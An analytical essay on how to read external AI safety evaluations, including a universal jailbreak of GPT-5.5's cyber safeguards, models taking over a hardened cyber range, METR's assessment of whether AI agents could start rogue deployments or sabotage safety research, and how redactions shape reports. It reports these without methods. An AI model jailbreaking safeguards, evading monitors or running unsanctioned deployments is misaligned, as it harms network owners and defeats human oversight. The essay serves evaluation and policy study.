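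An evaluator can sometimes estimate an upper limit on the risk from an untested class of attack by reasoning about how the safeguards work. If a filter checks every answer however the user asked, its success against three classes is some evidence that it will work against a fourth. This reasoning fails if the filter treats the fourth class differently. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI offers approved security users a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cyber requests but is still monitored. A null result for the public version would therefore not cover an attacker who took over one of those users' accounts.

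### The GPT-5.5 safeguard test

A success in one class, by contrast, puts a lower limit on $W$, even if the evaluator tests no other class. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop the universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied.

The result shows that the safeguards in the tested configuration did not reliably stop a skilled attacker from getting forbidden cyber content. It also refutes any claim that an expert would need weeks to bypass them. Both conclusions would hold even if every other approach had failed, so a high average score for the safeguards against a set of standard attacks would not change them.

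OpenAI chose the malicious cyber requests on the supplied list, so the results cannot be used to calculate a lower limit on the approach's success rate across all such requests. If OpenAI had instead drawn 20 at random and the approach had worked on every one, the 95% lower limit would be 86%. The approach may well work on other cyber requests, since one that failed on many of them would have been unlikely to succeed on the whole list. The list provides much weaker evidence about biology, where a company may use different filters.

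It is also uncertain how hard the weakness is to find. UK AISI's team made a single discovery after six hours, but it may have been lucky or unlucky. If experts discover such attacks at a constant rate, that result is compatible, at the 95% level, with an average search time from about 1.6 to 240 hours.

It is also unclear how much damage an attacker could do with the answers. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of UK AISI's multi-step attack simulations. Together with the safeguard result, this makes it plausible, but does not show, that an outsider could have used GPT-5.5 to take over a company network. A model may work less well while someone is forcing it past its safeguards, and a long attack gives more chances to detect it. According to the system card, OpenAI's protections for GPT-5.5 included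 a conversation monitor and enforcement against individual users. To support the claim about a takeover, an evaluator would have to run the simulation with all of these protections switched on.

OpenAI updated the safeguards after the test, but UK AISI did not verify the final configuration, according to dig.watch and The Decoder. The finding and the update therefore don't establish whether the attack worked on the released product.

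Even a successful fix may make little difference to an attacker. Suppose that two of the five attack classes succeed 90% and 85% of the time and the others never do. If the company completely blocks the 90% class, the average across classes falls from 35% to 17%, but $W$, the highest success rate of any class, falls only from 90% to 85%. If testers then repeated only the original attack, it would fail every time. To find out whether $W$ had changed much, they would need time to look for other attacks that work.

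OpenAI said that it tested the safeguards of its next model, GPT-5.6, more intensively than those of any earlier release. Its own experts and external testers tried a diverse set of approaches, and it used over 700,000 GPU hours (about 80 years on a single A100 chip) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It also said that it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again. This is a better process than a single test before release, and the human testers may have covered classes of attack that the automated search missed. But the GPU hours covered only one class, and a company's retest of its own fix does not replace the outside check that was missing for GPT-5.5.

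### The Zero Energy test

People can also read too much into an alarming result. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far, which simulates the network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether a model could find and exploit a route through a professionally designed network that had no deliberately planted route. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that UK AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The models had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems without instructions on how to do it.

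| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which gives a 95% lower limit of about 78% on its success rate. That limit applies to Zero Energy under the test conditions, several of which differ from what an attacker would meet elsewhere.

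| Condition in the test | Likely effect compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards switched off | Easier than using the public product |
| Automated protection on machines, but no security team watching | Easier |
| A router error let the models reach protected internal services from the start | Easier than starting outside |
| One Windows security feature off, and no updates from September 2026 or later | Easier than a fully updated network |
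| Small network with no cloud systems, real users or old equipment | Unclear, with fewer ways in but less to search |
| No internet access and no human guiding the model | Harder |

The router error let the models skip a stage of the attack. They still had no login credentials, but UK AISI considered their position equivalent to having already compromised part of the network. The test is therefore much better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can break into one.

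A rough way to see how the conditions fit together is to write the chance of a successful attack on a real company as a product, with each factor conditional on the ones before it:

$$P=s\,f\,m\,u.$$

Here $s$ is the chance that the attacker gets the model to cooperate, $f$ the chance of gaining a foothold in the network, $m$ the chance that the model gets from that foothold to control of the network, and $u$ the chance that nobody stops it. Zero Energy measured $m$ for one network. If $m$ were also 78% on a real network, and $s$, $f$ and $u$ were 10%, 20% and 30%, the attack would succeed about 0.5% of the time. The values for $s$, $f$ and $u$ are invented, and the test provides almost no evidence about their real values.

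A low chance per company can still mean many compromised companies. For an attacker with a model without safeguards, $s=1$ and the chance rises to 4.7%. Such an attacker could expect to compromise about 47 of 1,000 similar companies, for less than $200 each in model costs. Attackers can choose their targets as well as their attack classes, so the best-defended networks are a poor guide to the total harm.

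A run's length would matter more if a security team were present. If the team had a 10% chance of noticing the attack in each hour, a run of 15.4 hours would go unnoticed about 20% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's median run of 42.6 hours would go unnoticed only about 1% of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run, at 5 hours 18 minutes, about 57% of the time. The two models have the same perfect score on Zero Energy, but they might perform very differently against active defenders. The calculation assumes that a model wouldn't change its behaviour to avoid notice, which it had little reason to do on the range.

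The test supports some claims about real networks. A network can follow many standard defensive practices, pass an expert design review and still contain a route that a model can find without help. Automated protection on each machine may not stop the model. A company also shouldn't assume that an intruder with a foothold will lack the skill or money to go further, because a sufficiently capable model without safeguards can supply the skill cheaply. The test doesn't show that a member of the public could do any of this with the released GPT-6.2 Astra, that the model could get in from outside, or that it could evade a competent security team.

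NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) describes AI progress as changing the risk calculation for all organisations. This broad conclusion is reasonable as a judgement about the direction of risk. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the news in April was that a model had completed a range with weaker security and a planted route. But no organisation should treat the 12 out of 12 result as its own chance of a break-in.

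GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are also easy to misread because the network had no planted route. On the earlier ranges, UK AISI knew a route existed, so a failure meant that the model had missed it. If GPT-5.6 Sol had been the only model tested, its failures might have meant that the network was secure, but the Astra runs showed that a route existed. UK AISI also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

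GPT-5.6 Sol may still be dangerous despite these failures. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model could discover and exploit serious, previously unknown flaws in several real systems, including mobile operating systems and databases. A model can be dangerous at one kind of attack while failing at another, so a low score on one range does not put an upper limit on its overall danger, just as a few failed attack classes do not put one on $W$. Irregular, too, tested without the public product's safeguards, and it warned against treating the results as a direct measure of real-world misuse.

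### Why UK AISI saw support for the "Critical" rating

OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its Preparedness Framework, when it released the model in November. UK AISI said its results supported that rating for both Astra models. The results can support the rating despite the many caveats because the rating is about what a model can do, while most of the caveats concern what an attacker could achieve in practice.

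According to OpenAI, a model reaches the threshold if it can find previously unknown flaws, from minor to severe, in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a novel end-to-end attack on a hardened target when given only the general goal.

Zero Energy matches much of the definition's wording about end-to-end attacks. The target was hardened, and the models received only a goal and developed their own techniques. UK AISI reported "original and experimental security research", which it had not seen in its ranges before. Switching off the safeguards was also right for a question about ability. The lack of a security team matters less here than for predicting real attacks, because OpenAI's statement of the definition does not mention active defenders.

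The match is weakest on "end-to-end", because a model that starts with access to internal services has not shown that it can carry out the whole attack. Someone could also reasonably argue that the router error made the network less hardened than UK AISI intended. The result is therefore good evidence for the rating, but not enough to settle it alone. UK AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better harness, a bigger budget or human guidance might have improved them.

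Evidence for the exploit-development route is more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, but none in the "Elite" category. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored between 14% and 17% at the same three levels. Astra's higher score on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that the difficulty labels are imprecise. Astra appears to have a serious and rapidly growing ability to develop exploits, but not the ability to break into many of the best-defended systems at will.

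### Matching the attacker to the claim

OpenAI recommends that a safeguard test match the adversary described in the claim it is meant to support. To support a claim about expert misuse, testers should use the strongest credible attack within a defined budget, including any special software an expert would build. If they only reword prompts and fail to get past the safeguard, the result supports a claim about simple prompting and may hide how severe an expert's attack could be. OpenAI also warns that a test with too large a budget can make a problem look more likely or more severe than it is.

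| Claim | Suitable attacker | Too weak | Too generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users won't get forbidden help through casual attempts | Untrained people with an hour each | A fixed list of blunt requests | An expert with custom software |
| A determined amateur won't succeed | Amateurs with several weeks and access to published methods | Volunteers with an hour each | Experts who know how the filters work |
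| An expert won't succeed within a week | Experts with 40 hours and their own software | Amateurs who reword prompts | Experts with six months and accounts that the company never bans |
| A hostile government won't succeed | A large team with months, money and stolen accounts | A few experts for a week | A team whose powers no government has |

If an expert team fails, amateurs using the same approaches would probably fail too, and if an amateur succeeds, an expert probably would as well. The other two outcomes, an amateur's failure and an expert's success, are little evidence about the other group. An evaluator who can run only one test might therefore choose a strong attacker, because a failure would then be evidence about the most people. If the strong attacker succeeds, the evaluator still has to find out how weak an attacker could be and also succeed.

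The GPT-5.5 test fits a claim about experts well. It is weaker evidence about the public, because a large number of amateurs can make up for their lack of skill. Suppose experts take six hours on average to find a working attack and amateurs take 100 times as long, or 600 hours. If 1,000 amateurs each spend an hour on independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 81%. The others may then only need to copy the method. A claim about amateurs should therefore specify how many there are and whether they share what they find.

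A very strong attacker also makes progress harder to see. If the testers have enough time and skill to break every system, a company that has greatly improved its safeguards gets the same result as one that has done nothing. The testers could also report how long each break took, since going from six hours to 60 would be a useful improvement even though both systems failed. But the time one team takes to break a system varies so much that a comparison would need several independent teams.

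Reading a generous test as a realistic one can do practical harm. If a company treated Zero Energy as proof that the public GPT-6.2 Astra could break into hardened networks, it might restrict the product so heavily that security staff could no longer use it to find flaws, while attackers using another model would be unaffected. An organisation might also spend money on keeping intruders out of its network, when the test is mainly a reason to detect them sooner and limit what they can reach.

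Test conditions that are generous to attackers today may not stay that way. Few attackers now have a frontier model without safeguards, though someone who stole the weights would. Such attackers could become common if an open-weight model of similar ability were released, since users can remove its refusals themselves. UK AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in 2025, and later found smaller gaps. It cautioned that these findings don't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in cyber ability.

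Zero Energy's attacker was also weaker than some real ones. UK AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human, and a skilled criminal who steps in when the model gets stuck might do better than the model alone. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) described plans to base the institute's ranges on models of risk and to include defensive tools. Zero Energy has such tools but, like the earlier ranges, no active defenders. UK AISI plans to give the next version two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside, so that it can measure breaking in and moving through the network separately.

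## What the evaluator may publish

Readers see only the results that the evaluator's agreement with the company allows it to publish. These agreements usually begin with confidentiality, because people who work with unreleased models learn things that rivals and attackers would like to know. METR (2026) sorts its sensitive information into six levels, from public to siloed within the organisation. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know what an unreleased model can do or which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename. This makes leaks less likely, but it also means few METR staff can question a judgement about such a model.

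Companies often have rights over the report as well. A right of redaction lets the company remove particular information while the evaluator publishes the rest. A right of approval, or veto, lets it block the report or require changes before publication. A right to withdraw lets it end the project before there is anything to publish. Readers may notice a redaction, but they may never learn of a veto or a withdrawal.

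Some companies can also change the wording. METR (2026) stated that it wrote the first draft of its summary of an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, that Anthropic could then review and edit the draft, and that METR approved the final text. Readers can't see what the draft said. OpenAI had a legal right to block parts of the text of the GPT-5.6 Sol report.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It examined whether the agents had the means, a motive, and an opportunity given the companies' safeguards.

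METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation or kept one running while the company made a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

The conclusion doesn't cover indirect ways of undermining human control. An agent could slip flaws into safety research or give its developers slanted advice while doing its assigned work. It would not need a rogue deployment to do this, so a finding that rogue deployments would be fragile offers little reassurance about these risks.

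METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which parts of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. No company had the right to approve the public text. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements that required it to submit certain reports for approval. The companies saw a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response.

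The companies still had considerable influence. A company could withdraw silently and for any reason until it had approved the release of any of its non-public information. It could also redact or anonymise information about itself, and METR explicitly mentioned such changes only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR also made concessions because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims.

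According to METR, the unflattering claims were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. A careful editor would cut many such claims. But if METR did not hold flattering claims to the same standard, the report could make the companies look better than the evidence did, even if every sentence in it was true.

The lack of comparisons between companies is a more definite loss. METR found that the companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A customer or regulator would want to know which company's were weakest, but METR tried not to draw attention to such differences.

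Silent withdrawal is the hardest of these terms for a reader to account for. The report names four participants, and it would list the same four if a fifth company had joined and then left. There is no evidence that this happened. But the option could have affected the text even if no company used it, because a company that can leave without explanation is in a strong position to ask for softer wording. However, METR was asking companies to join a process with no established template, and some might have refused if they couldn't leave quietly.

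METR later told its supporters that the project's breadth and depth of access had let it bound the risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects". METR had also warned in the report that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. These statements are compatible because better access removed some caveats about what METR could find out, but not those about what it could publish.

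Readers can check part of the evidence. METR took some incidents of bad behaviour from system cards and other public reports, but companies reported others to METR privately, and readers have to take those on trust. Readers also have to trust the companies' statements that they did not intentionally train their models' reasoning to look legible.

### What redaction statements tell readers

A redaction statement is an evaluator's note on what the company removed and whether the conclusions depended on it. METR's statements have varied considerably.

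| METR report | What METR stated about redactions or missing evidence | What a reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, 2025 | OpenAI's redactions did not affect the conclusions | The exact assurances OpenAI gave |
| Review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | No redactions that Anthropic asked it to comment on, but much non-public evidence | Whether Anthropic had good reason to leave that evidence out |
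| Frontier Risk Report | No important redactions except where noted | How much the companies removed that METR considered less important |
| Review of the research section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | The review describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions | The redacted details themselves |
| Assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative | How strongly that evidence supports the conclusions |

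A company may have removed material from a report even when the statement about redactions is reassuring. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR did not mention the removal of what it called "interesting pieces of color" that supported its key claims. METR decided which redactions were important, a judgement it acknowledged was subjective. It was the outsider best placed to decide because it had seen the material, but it also had a relationship with the companies to protect.

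A redaction can make an evaluator's conclusion harder to check even if it leaves the conclusion unchanged. According to Sato, OpenAI's redactions from the GPT-5 report included details of the assurance checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. METR had read the extracts, so removing them did not change what it believed, but readers had less evidence for judging whether the reasoning looked innocent.

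An evaluator can assess redactions much better if it has both the redacted and unredacted versions of a document. For its October 2025 review of Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report, METR received the unredacted report and an unredacted draft of a review by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. METR could therefore see what each redaction removed and whether the team had raised concerns that the report did not address.

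A company can withhold evidence by leaving it out of a document as well as by redacting it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report summarised the results of internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey, but left out much of the underlying evidence. This omission was a larger gap than the redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR had not reviewed whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

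### How withdrawal and redaction distort the record

An invented example shows how silent withdrawal and redaction mislead readers in different ways. Suppose evaluators assess 100 firms, 20 of which have a serious problem. They find it in 12 of the 20, miss it in the other eight, and raise no false alarms. Six of those 12 firms then suppress the finding, either by withdrawing or by redacting it so thoroughly that the report looks clean.

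| | Reports published | Adverse reports | Clean-looking reports | Clean-looking reports that hide a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 100 | 12 | 88 | 8 (9%) |
| Silent withdrawal | 94 | 6 | 88 | 8 (9%) |
| Redaction | 100 | 6 | 94 | 14 (15%) |

Withdrawal makes the industry look healthier by lowering the share of adverse reports from 12% to about 6% when 20% of the firms have a problem. It does not make a clean-looking report less reliable, because the six firms that withdraw have no report at all. Redaction distorts the share of adverse reports about as much, and it also makes each clean-looking report less reliable. Redaction is therefore the greater risk for someone deciding whether to rely on a particular firm.

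If the public knew which 100 firms had started, withdrawing would be close to admitting a problem, since in this example every firm that withdraws has one. The public can't make that inference if the evaluator doesn't disclose which firms started. Suppose that another 100 firms never took part, and 20 of them also have a serious problem. An outsider would see 106 firms without a report, the six that withdrew and the 100 that never took part, and 26 of them would have a problem. That is about 25%, not much above the 20% for firms in general.

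To generalise, let $b$ be the share of firms with a problem, $d$ the chance that the evaluator finds it, and $s$ the share of findings that firms suppress. The share of clean-looking reports that hide a problem is

$$h_{\text{withdrawal}}=\frac{b(1-d)}{1-bd},\qquad h_{\text{redaction}}=\frac{b(1-d+ds)}{1-bd(1-s)}.$$

Better access increases $d$ but can't make up for heavy redaction. If an evaluator found every problem and firms redacted half the findings, 11% of the clean-looking reports would still omit a problem. The figure would be 9% for an evaluator who found only 60% of problems but could publish them all.

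Redaction statements help, but they don't solve the problem. Suppose evaluators warn readers whenever a firm removes important evidence, and 20 healthy firms also remove some to protect trade secrets. Of the 94 clean-looking reports, 26 then carry a warning, and six of those (23%) are about firms with a hidden problem. Of the 68 without a warning, eight (12%) are. A hidden problem is about twice as likely when there is a warning, but most of the firms with warnings are healthy.

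The example is harsher than many real redactions because it assumes that the whole finding is removed. A company may instead let the evaluator publish a finding without the evidence for it, as Anthropic did in November 2026.

### METR's acceleration assessment at Anthropic

METR's November assessment asked how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

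METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
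| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

As with GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the 95% interval leaves out an important source of uncertainty. The estimate of 1.4 falls outside the interval because including other developers' models changes the analysis. METR suggested that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

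METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and described this as substantially uncertain. Suppose that 80% is right and applies to the extra speed. If Anthropic were moving at 1.3 times its earlier pace, AI would have added 24% of the earlier pace, and at three times, it would have added 160%. Those two cases would lead to very different estimates of how soon AI could take over the research, even before accounting for uncertainty about the 80%.

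*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks. Readers can therefore do little to assess the second finding. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

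Readers can check some of the reasoning by comparing the published estimates to see how much the result depends on the method, and by testing Anthropic's released models to see whether the scores look plausible. But the case for acceleration depends heavily on models that Anthropic had not released. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

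Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to test the unreleased models, and instead worked from interviews and Anthropic's records. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for information. Readers therefore have to trust that METR described the records fairly, and both they and METR have to trust Anthropic's scores. Outsiders could test any model that Anthropic later releases, but it may never release some of them.

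Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. This may be right, since METR called the redacted evidence the most informative for its conclusions, but much of that evidence was ambiguous. METR's overall estimate of about 2 is also close to the 1.9 from the main AECI analysis, so the published evidence alone gives the estimate reasonable support. The redactions weaken the finding about bottlenecks more, because METR could not show readers much of the analysis behind it.

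METR's redaction statement at least shows readers where the evidence is thin. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on them. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and stated that it had described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some of these descriptions are vague because clear ones would have revealed what Anthropic wanted removed.

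### Reasons for redaction

Anthropic withholds information to prevent misuse and protect commercial secrets. In the acceleration assessment, it also did so to avoid speeding up its rivals.

Evaluators usually have good reason to withhold information that would help attackers. During METR's work on the Frontier Risk Report, a researcher acting in place of an AI model disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. The public needs to know that this was possible, but step-by-step instructions could help an attacker or a future model do the same. An evaluator can often publish the finding without the method, and readers lose little.

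Commercial secrecy is a legitimate reason too, but outsiders find it harder to judge. A company may honestly consider a figure sensitive and also be glad that nobody will see it. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published the assessment. The timing does not show that the offering influenced the redactions, but it is a reason to have someone other than the company confirm that each redaction fits its stated purpose.

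The concern about speeding up rivals is unusual because acting on it serves both safety and the company's interests. If one use of AI had doubled the pace of a company's research, publishing the details could help other companies do the same and leave everyone with less time to make the technology safe. Withholding the details also preserves the company's lead. This conflict is especially sharp in a study of acceleration, because the best evidence of the pace of research may also reveal how to increase it.

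Evaluators could make redactions easier to interpret by stating whether the missing evidence suggested more or less risk. For example, an evaluator could report that a company removed ten important pieces of evidence, nine of which suggested more risk. Such a count would reveal little about methods and would discourage a company from keeping only the reassuring evidence. It would work less well for ambiguous evidence, as in METR's assessment.

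### Cotra's case for publishing evidence

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Cotra, writing personally and not for METR, thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims. The companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine its developers. Cotra therefore thinks evaluators should work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk and finding creative ways to test them.

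Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they could examine the evidence on difficult scientific questions themselves instead of relying on the evaluators' judgement. Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn how others handle problems such as monitoring, in enough detail to try the same methods. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help develop safety standards. Outsiders could tell which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies.

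The last benefit addresses a weakness of deep access that would get worse if evaluators published only their verdicts. If two evaluators each spend three months inside a company and report only that the risk is low, outsiders cannot tell that one did careful work and the other did not. A company that wanted an easy assessment could then choose the less careful evaluator without harming its reputation. If both evaluators publish their evidence and methods, the careless one risks exposure.

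The first benefit depends on companies learning from one another, which Cotra wants, while Anthropic redacts information to avoid speeding up its rivals. These aims conflict directly only when the same information would both improve rivals' safety practices and speed up their progress, as it often would in research on acceleration. Cotra's examples are safety practices, such as alignment training and monitoring, and a company could publish much more about its monitoring without revealing how it trains its most capable models.

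Published evidence needs to come with a clear account of what is missing, because publishing more evidence would not solve the problem of selection. If a company removed the worst evidence and released hundreds of pages of the rest, readers could examine those pages carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion. They might even be more confident in it because they had checked so much.

A rule that evaluators must publish their evidence might also lead companies to show them less. A company could reasonably give an evaluator training data that it would never let the public see. METR's acceleration assessment illustrates this trade-off, because it combined unusually deep access with heavy redaction. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if the report could not have appeared otherwise. He also suggests that the US Congress should want to see the full report. A verdict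 based on secret evidence is more useful than no verdict, provided that the evaluator says how much of the evidence is secret. A second evaluator who saw the same material could provide some check on the first without making the material public.

Cotra acknowledges that evaluators can't be perfectly transparent, partly because they are short of time. METR's report on the attack on Hugging Face included an appendix on its methods, but not its code or the prompts it gave to the AI models that searched the transcripts. Cotra thinks a careful reader can still interpret the findings about as well as Cotra can. That is plausible for findings about what the agents did, since METR could quote their messages. It is less plausible for behaviour that METR looked for and did not find, because a reader without the prompts can't judge how likely the searches were to find it.

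### The pull of future access

An evaluator usually hopes to work with a company again, and this can soften a report even when the company has no right to edit it. METR acknowledged this effect on the Frontier Risk Report. METR can't do this kind of work unless the companies give it access.

An evaluator that cares only about informing the public would feel the same pull. Suppose that publishing one more unflattering claim is worth $v$ to the public, that the evaluator's future work with the company is worth $L$, and that the claim raises the chance of losing access by $q$. An evaluator that weighs only these consequences would publish the claim if

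$$v>qL.$$

If the future work is worth 20 times as much as the claim, the evaluator will leave the claim out when publishing it would raise the chance of losing access by more than 5 percentage points. It might do the same next year for the same reason. Each omission would be defensible by itself, but the evaluator would keep withholding criticism to protect access that exists mainly to make criticism possible.

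The calculation leaves out the evaluator's reputation, which favors publishing criticism. An evaluator known to leave out criticism is less useful to readers, and therefore to a company that wants to show it has nothing to hide. A company that drops a respected evaluator after a harsh report may also attract suspicion. These incentives work only if outsiders can see what happened, so they are weak when a company can withdraw silently or the evaluator removes a claim before anyone else has read it.

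Terms agreed in advance can reduce the pull by making $q$ smaller. If a contract guarantees access for two years, the evaluator can't lose access in the second year because of a harsh report in the first. A fixed publication schedule also lets readers notice a missing report, whereas they wouldn't expect one from a project the company never announced. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, recommends in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that assessments be continuous and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly.

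Naming safety claims in advance would also help readers notice what a report leaves out. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify in public reports. If a company announced five claims and the report covered only four, readers could ask about the fifth. But they would not know to ask about a problem the evaluator had found that none of the claims mentioned, so the evaluator would also need the freedom to report on matters outside the list.

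## How companies and the press summarise the reports

Few people read a full evaluation report. Most see an executive summary, a passage in a system card, a press release or a headline, which have less room for qualifications. A qualification can disappear because the evaluator wrote a conclusion that is easy to quote without its limits, because the company selected the parts that suited it, or because a journalist or editor cut the text to fit.

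On the day METR published its November 2026 assessment at Anthropic, summaries of the main finding left out several of its limits. Chan and Huamani covered the assessment for the Associated Press, a news agency whose stories many local outlets reprint. WGAU, a radio station, added a one-sentence text for social media to its copy of the story. KSL, a Utah news site, added a list of takeaways to its copy, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

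| Text | Description of Anthropic's progress | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| METR's report | Probably around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising | |
| AP's first sentence | "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", according to an independent group | The range, the kind of task, the exact period of comparison |
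| WGAU's social media text | "twice as quickly as last year" | "Around", and who made the estimate |
| KSL's takeaway | "accelerating AI development twice as fast as last year" | The difference between speed and acceleration |

Dropping "around" matters little, but changing the comparison period is more confusing. METR's benchmark analysis dates the faster growth from October 2025, so Anthropic was already on the faster trend a year before the story. Read literally, AP's sentence describes a further doubling since then.

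KSL's takeaway is further from the finding. METR estimated that the rate of capability growth had about doubled, but "accelerating twice as fast" means that the rate at which growth speeds up had doubled. If the earlier growth was steady, that second rate was zero, and doubling it would leave growth unchanged. Most readers will guess what KSL meant, but someone who extrapolates from the sentence could go badly wrong.

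### How evaluators word their conclusions

Some conclusions are hard to shorten fairly. In the executive summary of its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) agreed that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. But METR considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this, and would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It agreed because of what had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field.

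A journalist could accurately write either "METR agrees that catastrophic risk is very low" or "METR finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate". But the first would imply that Anthropic's report supplied evidence that came from elsewhere, and the second would suggest a danger that METR did not see. METR makes both points in the last sentence of its summary, so quoting that sentence in full would keep them together.

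METR also found a mistake in one of Anthropic's own summaries. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about using the model and counted one missing answer as negative. A single answer can noticeably change the result of a small survey, though METR considered the sample too small to provide much evidence about overall risk anyway.

Where an evaluator puts a qualification also matters. METR places its redaction statement above the findings, and kept it at the top when it published only the executive summary of its Frontier Risk Report in its newsletter. A reader who never opened the full report would still learn that the companies had some control over the evidence.

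The limits of METR's time-horizon graph are easier to miss because METR published many of them in a separate note, and people can share the graph without it. For example, METR explained in the note that measuring the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If faulty tasks capped every model's score at 98%, METR would estimate every model's 99% time horizon as zero.

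In headlines such as "AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work", from Faisal's article on recent models, "can finish" suggests reliability, whereas METR's usual measure is the task length at which a model fails half the time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* blames METR for part of the problem, saying it has been less upfront about its reliance on a small, biased sample of its staff's peers. The essay also treats the graph's popularity as a sign that flawed research can win over even experts if it looks rigorous and fits a story they already accept. METR has been open about many other limits, but people who see only the graph miss caveats published in a separate note.

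### What companies select

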